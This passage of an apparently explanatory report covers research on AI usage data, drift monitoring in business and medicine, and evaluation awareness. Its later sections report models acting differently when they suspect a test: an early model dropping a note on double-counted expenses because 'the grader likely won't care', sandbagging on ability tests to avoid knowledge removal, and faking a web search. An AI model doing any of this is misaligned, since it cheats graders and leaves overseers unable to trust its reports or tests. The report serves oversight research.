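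Clio is much worse at finding rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio could also miss many of the 30,000 daily failures in the earlier example if they were scattered across unrelated topics.

Strauss and colleagues criticised Anthropic for using Clio only on its consumer app. The published results do cover only that app, but Tamkin and colleagues mention that Anthropic also ran Clio on some of its business traffic for safety investigations. Anthropic kept those results private.

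Chatterji and colleagues, a team of economists and OpenAI staff, used automatic classifiers on messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, which would be about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025. To relate messages to users' jobs and education, the researchers used a secure system that, according to United Nations University, answered only approved queries and returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Researchers can therefore study some user context without seeing anyone's conversations.

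The sample was designed to describe ordinary use and is much less suitable for finding harm. It left out users who said they were under 18, accounts that OpenAI had banned, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Some of these exclusions were made for good reasons, but they removed many of the people a study of misuse or teenagers' wellbeing would need.

By 2026 outsiders could get summaries of model use more often. OpenAI offered downloadable statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals, which contained classifier results but no messages. The podcast The Context Window reported that OpenAI updated them monthly, that Anthropic's newer reports covered some business use, and that Google had studied 15 million interactions with its AI products.

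This was an improvement, but the companies still chose which questions to ask and whose messages to count. Outsiders can depend on those choices even when they have their own data. Another study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but sorted them mainly into OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories, because the only descriptions of ChatGPT use across the whole population used those categories. Outsiders often can't check a company's results, either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyzed conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be released, so it repeated the analysis on the public WildChat dataset.

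### How much scarcity explains

Academics can easily get a model to test, but they can't watch a popular one in use without the cooperation of a company that has little reason to give it. This probably affected what they studied.

Researchers' response to the public collections supports this explanation. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool for browsing chat logs, and people at 962 internet addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times in two months. Other researchers have since used WildChat to study misuse, unnoticed failures and changes in users' habits. Researchers evidently wanted more deployment data than they had, although nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have been testing models.

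The main objection is that companies weren't short of data. If scarcity were the chief cause of the imbalance, a much larger share of corporate than academic research should have been about real use. Instead, a slightly smaller share of corporate papers covered high-risk uses, and when Strauss and colleagues had chatbots sort the testing papers, the split between pre-deployment and post-deployment work seems to have been similar for both groups.

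This objection is strong against the claim that a shortage of data explains what companies published. It is weaker against the same claim about academic research, because academics couldn't see the companies' data. But academics lacked data partly because of company decisions, so a full explanation has to cover why the companies withheld so much.

Companies may also have studied their data without publishing the results, as they often do with misuse. The lack of published studies is therefore better evidence of how willing they are to publish than of how much monitoring they did.

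### Why companies kept quiet

Strauss and colleagues think the companies were protecting themselves. Detailed logs might show that a model was biased, leaked private information or manipulated people. Publishing such findings would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the company, and could also damage its reputation, invite regulation and help its competitors. Strauss and colleagues mention lawsuits against Character.ai, a company whose chatbots play characters, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also blame ideas about existential risk, which they say led researchers to look for danger in the model itself and neglect how people use it.

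The companies' explanations are more sympathetic. Tamkin and colleagues write that users share sensitive personal and business information, that reading conversations can distress reviewers, and that millions of messages a day are too many for people to read. Security is another reason, because a detailed account of successful misuse might teach others how to do it. Zhao and colleagues faced the same problem with WildChat. They printed one jailbreak in full but offered the others only to safety researchers who could justify the request.

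Both sides agree that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data. Tamkin and colleagues say that companies face pressure not to release it "even if it would be in the public interest", because a company's competitors could learn about its customers. The two sides disagree about how much privacy and security contributed to companies not releasing the data, and how much fear of lawsuits and bad publicity did.

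Privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, even though it is a good reason to withhold conversations. If privacy were the main obstacle, companies that had learned to publish totals safely should have reported harms as readily as ordinary uses. But *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study, presents the study as evidence of how the technology "creates economic value". The study's main findings were about who used ChatGPT and for what, not how often it gave dangerous advice. This fits the explanation Strauss and colleagues prefer.

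Other publications include findings that a company concerned only with avoiding bad publicity would probably have withheld. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in one group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. OpenAI staff worked on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which examined a possible harm of the company's main product. In one of its experiments, small talk made up a growing share of conversations as people used ChatGPT more.

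Competition doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI revealed how many people used ChatGPT, how quickly that number was growing and what they used it for. Perhaps the market leader had more to gain than lose from publishing such figures. The volume of messages also explains little after 2024, when a company could process 100,000 conversations for $49. Volume is a better explanation for the years before AI models could summarise conversations cheaply and reliably, and the paper counts cover several of those years.

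Changing one condition at a time would give better evidence of why companies withhold data. If a company refuses to publish how often its chatbot encourages self-harm but gives the figure to a regulator that must keep it confidential, its main worry was probably publicity or competition. If it agrees to share the figure only after a law protects it from lawsuits based on it, liability mattered more. If it still refuses, but agrees once an independent expert has confirmed that nobody can identify individual users, privacy was a real obstacle.

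Nobody seems to have run such a comparison. Stein and Dunlop (2024) note in *Safe beyond sale* that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information voluntarily with public bodies. This suggests that the companies were concerned about more than publicity, but it doesn't show what else concerned them. They may have worried, for example, that a public body would regulate them or mishandle the data.

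Regular publication would provide another way to test whether companies withhold data to protect their reputations. If OpenAI added a measure of harm to its monthly statistics and dropped it after a bad month, outsiders would have good reason to suspect this motive.

### Proposals for access

Strauss and colleagues want companies to treat records of AI use somewhat like data on financial trades. For high-risk uses, a company would provide three continuous feeds. The first would contain records of events, with enough random noise added to hide any individual's contribution, a technique called differential privacy. The second would trace what the system did at each step, and the third would list the model's version, training methods and known limitations. A researcher could combine the feeds to check whether a problem began with a particular update.

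Access would depend on who was asking. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Strauss and colleagues also want legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who investigate them. They compare this protection to that of American banks, which must report suspicious transactions but can't be sued for reports made in good faith.

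The comparison with banks supports access for regulators more than for academics, because banks' reports are strictly confidential. Differential privacy also works much better for counts than for conversations. Tamkin and colleagues considered it for Clio but found it hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect safeguards and tested how well these worked together. A researcher could probably learn from the noisy feed how often a monitor raised an alarm, but she would need some of the text to judge whether the alarms were right.

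Stein and colleagues propose that governments take the leading role, and most of the data governments would request are less sensitive. Their suggestions include the number of users, how much each industry and region uses the models, how often a service is unavailable, and how often applications let a model use tools such as a web browser. Britain's statistics office already receives combined payment data from card companies, and can legally require businesses to answer some of its surveys. Governments could begin with voluntary requests, although the companies with the most to hide might be the least likely to answer. The EU's AI Act already imposes some duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents.

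They also want governments to connect different kinds of data, such as incident reports and usage data. An incident report might describe a hiring program that rejected applicants because of their names. Usage data would show how many employers relied on the same model, and therefore how many other applicants it might have affected. This would supply the denominator that incident databases lack. But totals by industry would reveal little about a model that deceived or disobeyed its users, because an investigator would need to see what it did in particular cases.

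The more useful the data are for finding wrongdoing, the more they threaten privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Even Clio's summaries may not be safe. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from them. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that governments could limit political freedom by scanning people's chats with AI. They compare the most extreme version of this scanning to proposals for scanning WhatsApp messages on users' phones.

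One proposed compromise is to monitor only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect most private conversations and could still expose agents that misbehave. It would do little for research on companion apps and lonely users, a neglected area where people also have the strongest claim to privacy.

Data donation avoids much of this conflict because users decide what to share, though other people they mention have no say. Donors won't be typical users, and few people who commit fraud will volunteer. But researchers can ask donors whether they followed a chatbot's advice and what happened, then contact them again months later. No company's logs contain those answers, so researchers might learn more about loneliness by following a few thousand donors for a year than by studying a million anonymous conversations.

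## Production software and medicine, where monitoring came earlier

AI companies had plenty of usage data but published little research on it, so access to data can't be the only thing that determines whether people study systems in use. Two older fields help show what else matters. Lenders, online shops and other businesses that depend on predictions made monitoring a routine part of engineering. Medicine has monitored drugs after approval for decades, though hospitals have been slower to monitor AI. Neither field had much reason to worry that a model was hiding its aims, so worry about a treacherous turn can't explain how much monitoring they did.

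### Two kinds of drift

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a literature review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), includes accounts of monitoring by businesses going back to 2017. That year Uber described Michelangelo, its in-house platform for running and monitoring models. LinkedIn and Amazon have since described their own systems.

Engineers use such systems partly to look for drift. One form is covariate shift, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* as a change in the inputs while their relation to the correct answers stays the same. In another form, concept drift, the inputs look the same but that relation changes.

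A lender's model shows why the difference matters. At launch, the model correctly estimates that 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones will default. Then one of two things happens:

| Situation | Salaried share of applicants | Salaried default rate | Self-employed default rate | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |
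| Concept drift | 80% | 6% | 10% | 6.8% |

After the covariate shift, the lender has riskier customers, but the model still estimates each customer's risk correctly. After the concept drift, perhaps because of a recession, the applicants look the same as they did at launch, but the model's estimate for most of them is a third of the true rate. An engineer who compared only the inputs would raise an alarm in the first case and miss the second.

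Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which an outcome such as seasonal flu becomes more or less common while its typical signs stay the same. Faults in the data can resemble drift too. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of someone changing a measurement from feet to yards. Ordinary software might crash after such a change, but a model may keep making predictions from the wrong numbers.

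### Detecting drift without the answers

Engineers can compare a model's current accuracy with its accuracy at launch if they learn the correct answers quickly. Otherwise, they often compare the model's inputs from two periods. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares one numeric input, such as applicants' income. It calculates the share of applicants below each income level in each period, then finds the largest difference between the two shares at any level.

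The more data there is, the smaller a gap can be and still count as statistically significant. With 200 applicants in each period, the gap has to reach about 14 percentage points at the usual 5% level. With a million in each, 0.2 points is enough. A busy company's tests can therefore flag many changes that make no difference to anyone. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity among the field's open problems.

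Engineers can also check whether the model's predictions have changed. In a study by Shergadwala and colleagues, one practitioner said their team used this check as "a proxy for model performance". It would miss the lender's concept drift, because the same applicants would get the same predictions as before.

Detecting concept drift requires some information about outcomes. If the real outcome takes too long to observe, an earlier one may serve instead. A hospital predicting readmissions within 90 days could check its model against readmissions within 30. It could also pay experts to label a few cases, chosen where the model seems least certain. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends tracking how often staff reject a model's advice. A high rate may mean that the advice is poor or the software presents good advice badly.

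Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to find out whether the prediction was right. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a warning leads a doctor to prevent an illness, the warning may look like a false alarm in the patient's record. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking proxies against whatever evidence becomes available later, using a sample that includes both flagged and unflagged cases.

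Only two of the 94 sources in the review monitored concept drift directly. That count probably overstates the neglect, since many others tracked accuracy, which harmful concept drift would reduce. But engineers looked far more often for changes in inputs, which are easier to measure.

### What the monitoring literature contains

Naveed and colleagues began with 7,186 search results and kept 37 academic publications and 57 other sources, mostly product websites and preprints. They wanted evidence about monitoring in practice, so they excluded methods that nobody had used outside a laboratory. Of the 94 sources, 78 presented a method or tool, and only nine of those tested it in live use:

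| Evidence offered | Academic publications | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Test in live use | 8 | 1 |
| Test on a dataset or in a controlled setting | 13 | 11 |
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 |

Evidence is therefore missing mainly from product websites. A third of the academic publications that presented a method tested it in live use. That is a respectable share, but it would have been lower if the review had included the many drift detectors that researchers have tried only on datasets. Companies also have to choose among the commercial tools, and a vendor's claim to have monitored 10 billion predictions doesn't show how many faults it caught.

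An earlier review by most of the same team covered 136 papers on monitoring and excluded large language models. Only two of those papers aimed to evaluate monitoring methods. The newer review used a separate search with different criteria, so its smaller number of sources doesn't mean the field has shrunk.

Naveed and colleagues found many techniques for detecting problems but little guidance on which problems to look for. An online shop's engineers, for example, can easily learn how to test whether their customers' ages have changed, but they will find much less help in deciding whether that matters more than a rise in complaints. Nineteen sources reported difficulty with such choices, including how much coverage to give up to save money, and nine offered some help. Nine reported that monitoring had no accepted standards, and only two tried to address this.

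All 13 practitioners whom Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed considered performance and data drift part of monitoring, but only five emphasised fairness, bias and keeping track of model versions. The sample was small, and two of the three researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software.

Finding a problem is also easier than explaining it. The most common complaint, raised in 31 of the 94 sources, was that faults were hard to trace to their cause. A bad recommendation might come from the model, corrupted data or the shop's own software, and none of the sources described monitoring every layer of a system.

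Even here, effects on people received less attention than technical faults. A recommendation program can stay accurate while its users become less satisfied, and Naveed and colleagues found few evaluations that measured what monitoring did for people or businesses. Neglect of these effects is therefore not unique to AI safety research.

### Drugs, and AI in hospitals

A drug company has to test a new drug in clinical trials before regulators approve it, and must then watch for harmful effects that the trials missed. Regulators don't accept either as a substitute for the other. Trials can easily miss rare reactions. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Among a million patients who take the drug after approval, about 100 would be harmed.

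Medical AI still lags in monitoring after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some companies may have had plans they didn't disclose. The FDA encourages continued monitoring, but in early 2025 its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use was still a draft.

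The best-known failure involved a model from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its performance is usually given as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at Michigan Medicine measured 0.63 among their own patients, no better than a simpler score already in use. Hundreds of health systems had adopted the model before the Michigan results came out in 2021.

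These figures come from different groups of patients, so they show that the model performed worse in a new place, not that it got worse over time. A hospital could have found this out before relying on the model, by testing it on past patients or running it alongside normal care with its warnings hidden from staff. Both would be evaluations, since nobody would use the model's warnings to treat patients. The case supports testing in each hospital at least as strongly as it supports monitoring.

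The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer example of change over time. In 2020 the patients, their treatments and the way staff recorded both differed from the models' training data, but the models kept making predictions with the same apparent confidence. No test before 2020 could have measured how they would perform under those conditions. The changes alone don't show how much worse the models became, because a change in inputs doesn't always make predictions less accurate.

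### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Dolin and colleagues object that hospitals usually check models by hand, at irregular intervals, and look only at average performance. They propose formal statistical tests with known error rates instead. One set of tests looks for changes in the data. Another asks whether the model has become worse by more than a stated margin:

- Null hypothesis: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
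- Alternative: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will accept. Keeping the two kinds of test separate matters because data can change without harming performance.

For example, suppose a diagnostic model was right in 90% of 2,000 cases before deployment, and the hospital will tolerate a drop of five percentage points. Staff later check a sample of recent cases and find that the model was right in 82%. This eight-point drop is statistically significant evidence, at the 5% level, that the true drop exceeds five points if they checked 1,000 cases, but not if they checked 200.

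One weakness of the proposal is that the test assumes the model is still good enough until the data show otherwise, so a hospital that checks few cases will seldom have to act. Dolin and colleagues consider the test particularly useful for showing that performance has held up, but failing to prove a large drop doesn't show that. A stricter rule would reverse the hypotheses and require the hospital to show that the drop was smaller than five points. In this example, with 200 cases and an accuracy of 82%, the hospital would then have to investigate further or stop using the model.

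Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital ran one independent test a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms across many tests. They also want hospitals to search for groups of patients whose results have worsened, because a stable average can hide them. But a drop that affects only a small group is harder to confirm because there are few labelled cases.

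An alternative is to keep retraining the model on new data so that it adapts. Dolin and colleagues reject this as the main safeguard because it needs a steady supply of correct answers, which hospitals often lack. Faults are also hard to trace in a model that is always changing.

### Why businesses monitored more

Both fields took up monitoring earlier even though they used methods from machine learning, which has a culture of benchmarks, so that culture can't by itself prevent monitoring. But company engineers did much of the work, and their jobs depended on keeping products running rather than on publishing papers. Benchmarks could still have influenced which problems academics chose.

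Businesses had several advantages. A shop that recommends products owns the records, sees within days whether customers buy the products, and loses money if they don't. Somebody in the company usually has to answer for the loss, though responsibility is often less clear than that. Thirty sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues reported problems such as missing skills or confusion over who was responsible for monitoring.

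Hospitals often had weaker forms of these advantages. Correct diagnoses can take months to establish, and experts who can label cases are expensive. Responsibility is also divided. Epic built the sepsis model and hospitals used it, so each could expect the other to check it.

Medical AI therefore suggests that monitoring can lag behind testing even when no one fears a sudden, irreversible catastrophe. This fits the explanation based on release decisions, since a company needs test results to get a product approved and may face weaker demands afterwards. Fear of catastrophe may still have influenced AI safety researchers, and comparing two fields that differ in many ways, including cost and regulation, can't isolate a single cause.

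### Where the comparison breaks down

A general-purpose model has no single task to measure its performance on, and many of its answers, such as advice about a divorce, may never be proved right or wrong. Changes in its inputs are also less informative. If the average age of loan applicants suddenly drops by ten years, the lender should probably investigate. But chatbot users ask about new subjects every week, and a drift test would detect this without showing whether the answers had become worse. Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their framework. They mention invented facts, varying answers to the same question and unsafe use among the problems the framework would have to cover to include them.

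Engineers have begun to build monitors for these models anyway, often by having one language model judge another's answers. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 50 sources on generative AI, of which 46 were outside the academic literature and 33 were product websites. They found little evidence of how well these automated judges agree with experts or users when conditions change. So the shortage of trusted methods that NIST's workshops identified persists, even though many tools are now for sale.

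Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company builds an app on another's model. The statistical tests rely on a model behaving the same way whether or not anyone is checking it. That is a safe assumption for a program that scores loan applications, but not necessarily for one that can detect when it is being tested.

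## Models that can tell a test from real use

Recent language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. It matters because the case for testing before release depends on a model behaving roughly the same in use as in tests.

People who say that a model "knows it's being tested" may mean that it can recognise a test, that it mentions the test in its written reasoning, or that it behaves differently because of the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for treating these separately. The evidence is strong for recognition and mixed for changes in behaviour.

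### Recognising a test

According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure how well models can tell a test from real use. They gave nine leading models transcripts from a set of 1,000, drawn from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUC, which here is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

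Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on 12 models, most of them newer, with 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They also found that such scores are easy to distort. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so they chose a separate set for each. Every model also rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural, although which model wrote them should have made no difference.

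OpenAI had a much better supply of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, and used other monitors to search its reasoning for signs of suspicion:

| What the monitor looked for | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, called the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
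| Its reasoning discussed how somebody would oversee or grade it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Its reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The near-perfect detection is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, and a person would probably make the same mistakes.

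### Mentioning it

Models vary greatly in how often they mention a test without being asked. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model refused or objected because it suspected a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous remarks of this kind from Sonnet 4.5 in 58% of its scenarios, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

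Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests much more readily than earlier models, but when AISI asked it to sort tests from real use, it did only about as well as they had. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5, yet was two or three percentage points better at recognising tests in some settings.

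A model that rarely says it is being tested may still have noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six open-weight models on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in activity separated benchmark questions from WildChat conversations moderately well in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best point in the network. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one.

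Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version of the model that was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its written reasoning, the model planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note. The tool's translations may be wrong. The example also doesn't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic was searching transcripts that other monitors had already flagged.

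There is also no steady trend in how much models mention tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them significantly more than earlier models, while Opus 5 mentioned them less than the models it was compared with. Anthropic could not explain the drop.

### Behaving differently

Apollo found that, in at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed strong awareness that it was being tested. That awareness may have made it honest, or the clumsiest scenarios may have been easy to recognize as tests and also given it little reason to be dishonest.

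A better way to test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior is to change that awareness while keeping the scenario the same. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with fake or artificial situations. In some scenarios the model then behaved worse, mostly by going along with harmful requests and leading suggestions. But even under the most damaging version of the suppression, it behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the model's apparent improvement.

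Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's alternative explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that suspicion removes a safeguard that would have worked in real use, and the experiment exaggerates how much worse the model behaves outside tests.

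Another approach is to tell the model that it is not being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a trait so they can study it. This one produced a marker in its output when it thought it was being tested. Telling it that the situation was not an evaluation cut the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can also be tested. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models.

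Results from ordinary models are inconsistent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test had a measurable effect on safety in open models, though six ways of measuring awareness barely agreed with one another. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which the rate of complying with requests varied by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

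A model may behave differently when it detects a test without planning to deceive. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic made them appear better at detecting tests. In one model, strengthening internal activity linked to sycophancy raised test awareness about as much as strengthening activity linked to scheming. The model may be behaving as researchers seem to want. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers, and suspected that detecting a test merely made the model's ethical principles more salient.

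AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report by Bengio and colleagues, states that some models can tell tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Heidari and colleagues mention a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

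### How much a test could miss

Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of tests, as GPT-5.2 did at worst, and mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, as GPT-5.2 did on average. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in one in 1,000 of the conversations it takes to be real. These last two assumptions are invented, and no one has found a model like this.

| | Expected cases of misbehaviour |
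|---|---|
| 10,000 tests, if the model could not recognise them | 10 |
| 10,000 tests, with awareness | 0.11 |
| One million real conversations, with awareness | about 946 |

Testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing. Running more tests of the same kind would improve their odds only slowly, because the model would mistake only 110 of every 10,000 for real use.

Awareness of being tested makes bad results harder to interpret as well as good ones. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini agents in which a more realistic environment, together with fewer nudges towards misbehaviour, reduced measured sabotage almost to zero. The earlier results may therefore have been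 partly a product of the test.

This problem most directly affects tests of what a model tends to do. These tests measure a choice, and that choice is no longer the one the testers intended if the model classifies the situation as harmless or as graded. Tests of ability are less vulnerable because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. Recognizing the test undermines their results only if the model deliberately does badly or uses that recognition to cheat.

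The evidence broadly fits this distinction. GPT-5.2 recognised ability tests as easily as alignment tests, but Williams and colleagues didn't see it mention alignment tests while taking them. Anthropic reviewed a small sample of Sonnet 4.5's dangerous-capability tests and found no deceptive or test-aware behaviour. However, Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed on ability tests when it had clues that a high score would lead developers to remove its knowledge.

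As models improve, developers can also rely less on measuring ability to show that a model is safe. Once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, as OpenAI judged Astra to be, the safety case depends more on how it will behave, and tests of behavior are the ones most undermined when a model can tell it is being tested.

### Making tests more realistic

The most obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish between clues in the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, and clues in the task itself. A request that a model help retrain its own replacement may be reasonable evidence of a test, no matter how convincing the environment is.

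To check whether models could tell a test from real use, researchers summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They then had an AI simulate the same tasks in a copy of the tool, which they had built by studying how the real one worked. Models saw a real transcript and a simulated one and had to pick out the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell that scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research were tests.

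In July 2026 AISI reported, in the Opus 5 system card, that Opus 5 could tell real records from simulated copies with 95% accuracy. Part of the rise from the earlier 62% came from better questions, so the two figures aren't comparable. With the same new questions, Opus 4.7 scored 72% and Opus 4.8 scored 86%, which suggests that newer models were also getting better at the task. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of AISI's main scenarios. AISI credited its more realistic environments for this, but still could not be confident that good results would carry over to real use.

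Testers could also accidentally hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. When a model remarks that it is in a test, AISI's simulator can go back and try a different approach. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may find conversations in which the model recognizes the test without showing it, rather than ones in which it doesn't recognize the test. They expect the effect to be small for now because the simulator does only a limited search.

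### Building tests from real traffic

A developer can build a test from real conversations instead of imitating them. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with one ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the team ran the same grader on real traffic to check whether the test had correctly predicted the model's behaviour. In all, they used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

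Test awareness was largely no longer a problem in these simulations. On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test.

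The simulation was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, on the measure the team had chosen in advance, it did not beat a simple forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

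Other limits are harder to remove. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations can't contain requests that people will make only when a model gains new abilities. Agents are difficult to simulate because a developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so a second model has to simulate the results of its actions. When Williams and colleagues gave the second model the original records, the relevant code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services, a detector could no longer tell simulated work from real work.

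Only a company with users has the data. The team tried WildChat as a public substitute, and it correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, which is encouraging for outsiders, but the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data.

These simulations are evaluations, but a developer that wants to use them also has to monitor its models after release. The simulations need a constant supply of deployment data, and the developer can check them only by measuring how the released models behave.

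### Releasing gradually

A developer can also let a small number of people use the model for real. Joey KL, on the forum LessWrong, proposed beta testing as an additional layer of assurance because evaluation awareness had weakened tests. He noted that companies already had internal and early-access users, but didn't seem to treat what they learned from these users systematically as evidence of safety.

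Anthropic's staff used early versions of Sonnet 4.5 for ordinary engineering, and another model checked about 10% of Sonnet's actions. The checks found rare lapses, such as weaker security settings than the user intended, but no attempts to hide them. Anthropic saw no surprising differences between Sonnet's behavior in tests and in this early use, and cited this as a reason to trust its test results despite the model's awareness of being tested.

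In the invented example above, 10,000 real conversations would contain about nine cases of misbehaviour, compared with 0.11 in the same number of tests. A modest pilot could therefore reveal misbehaviour that a large set of tests had missed, if the monitor detected it. The pilot wouldn't help much with rare, high-stakes situations, because few would arise among trusted users. It also wouldn't expose the kind of model Bostrom feared, one that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

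### Whether awareness caused the turn to monitoring

The dates suggest that researchers valued monitoring before they had much evidence that models could recognize tests. Hendrycks and colleagues named monitoring as one of four main problems in 2021, and experts overwhelmingly endorsed it in the 2023 survey. An early anecdote about test awareness dates from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a search exercise that somebody might have planted a sentence to see whether it was paying attention. Anthropic published Clio that same year, before Needham and colleagues had measured test awareness systematically.

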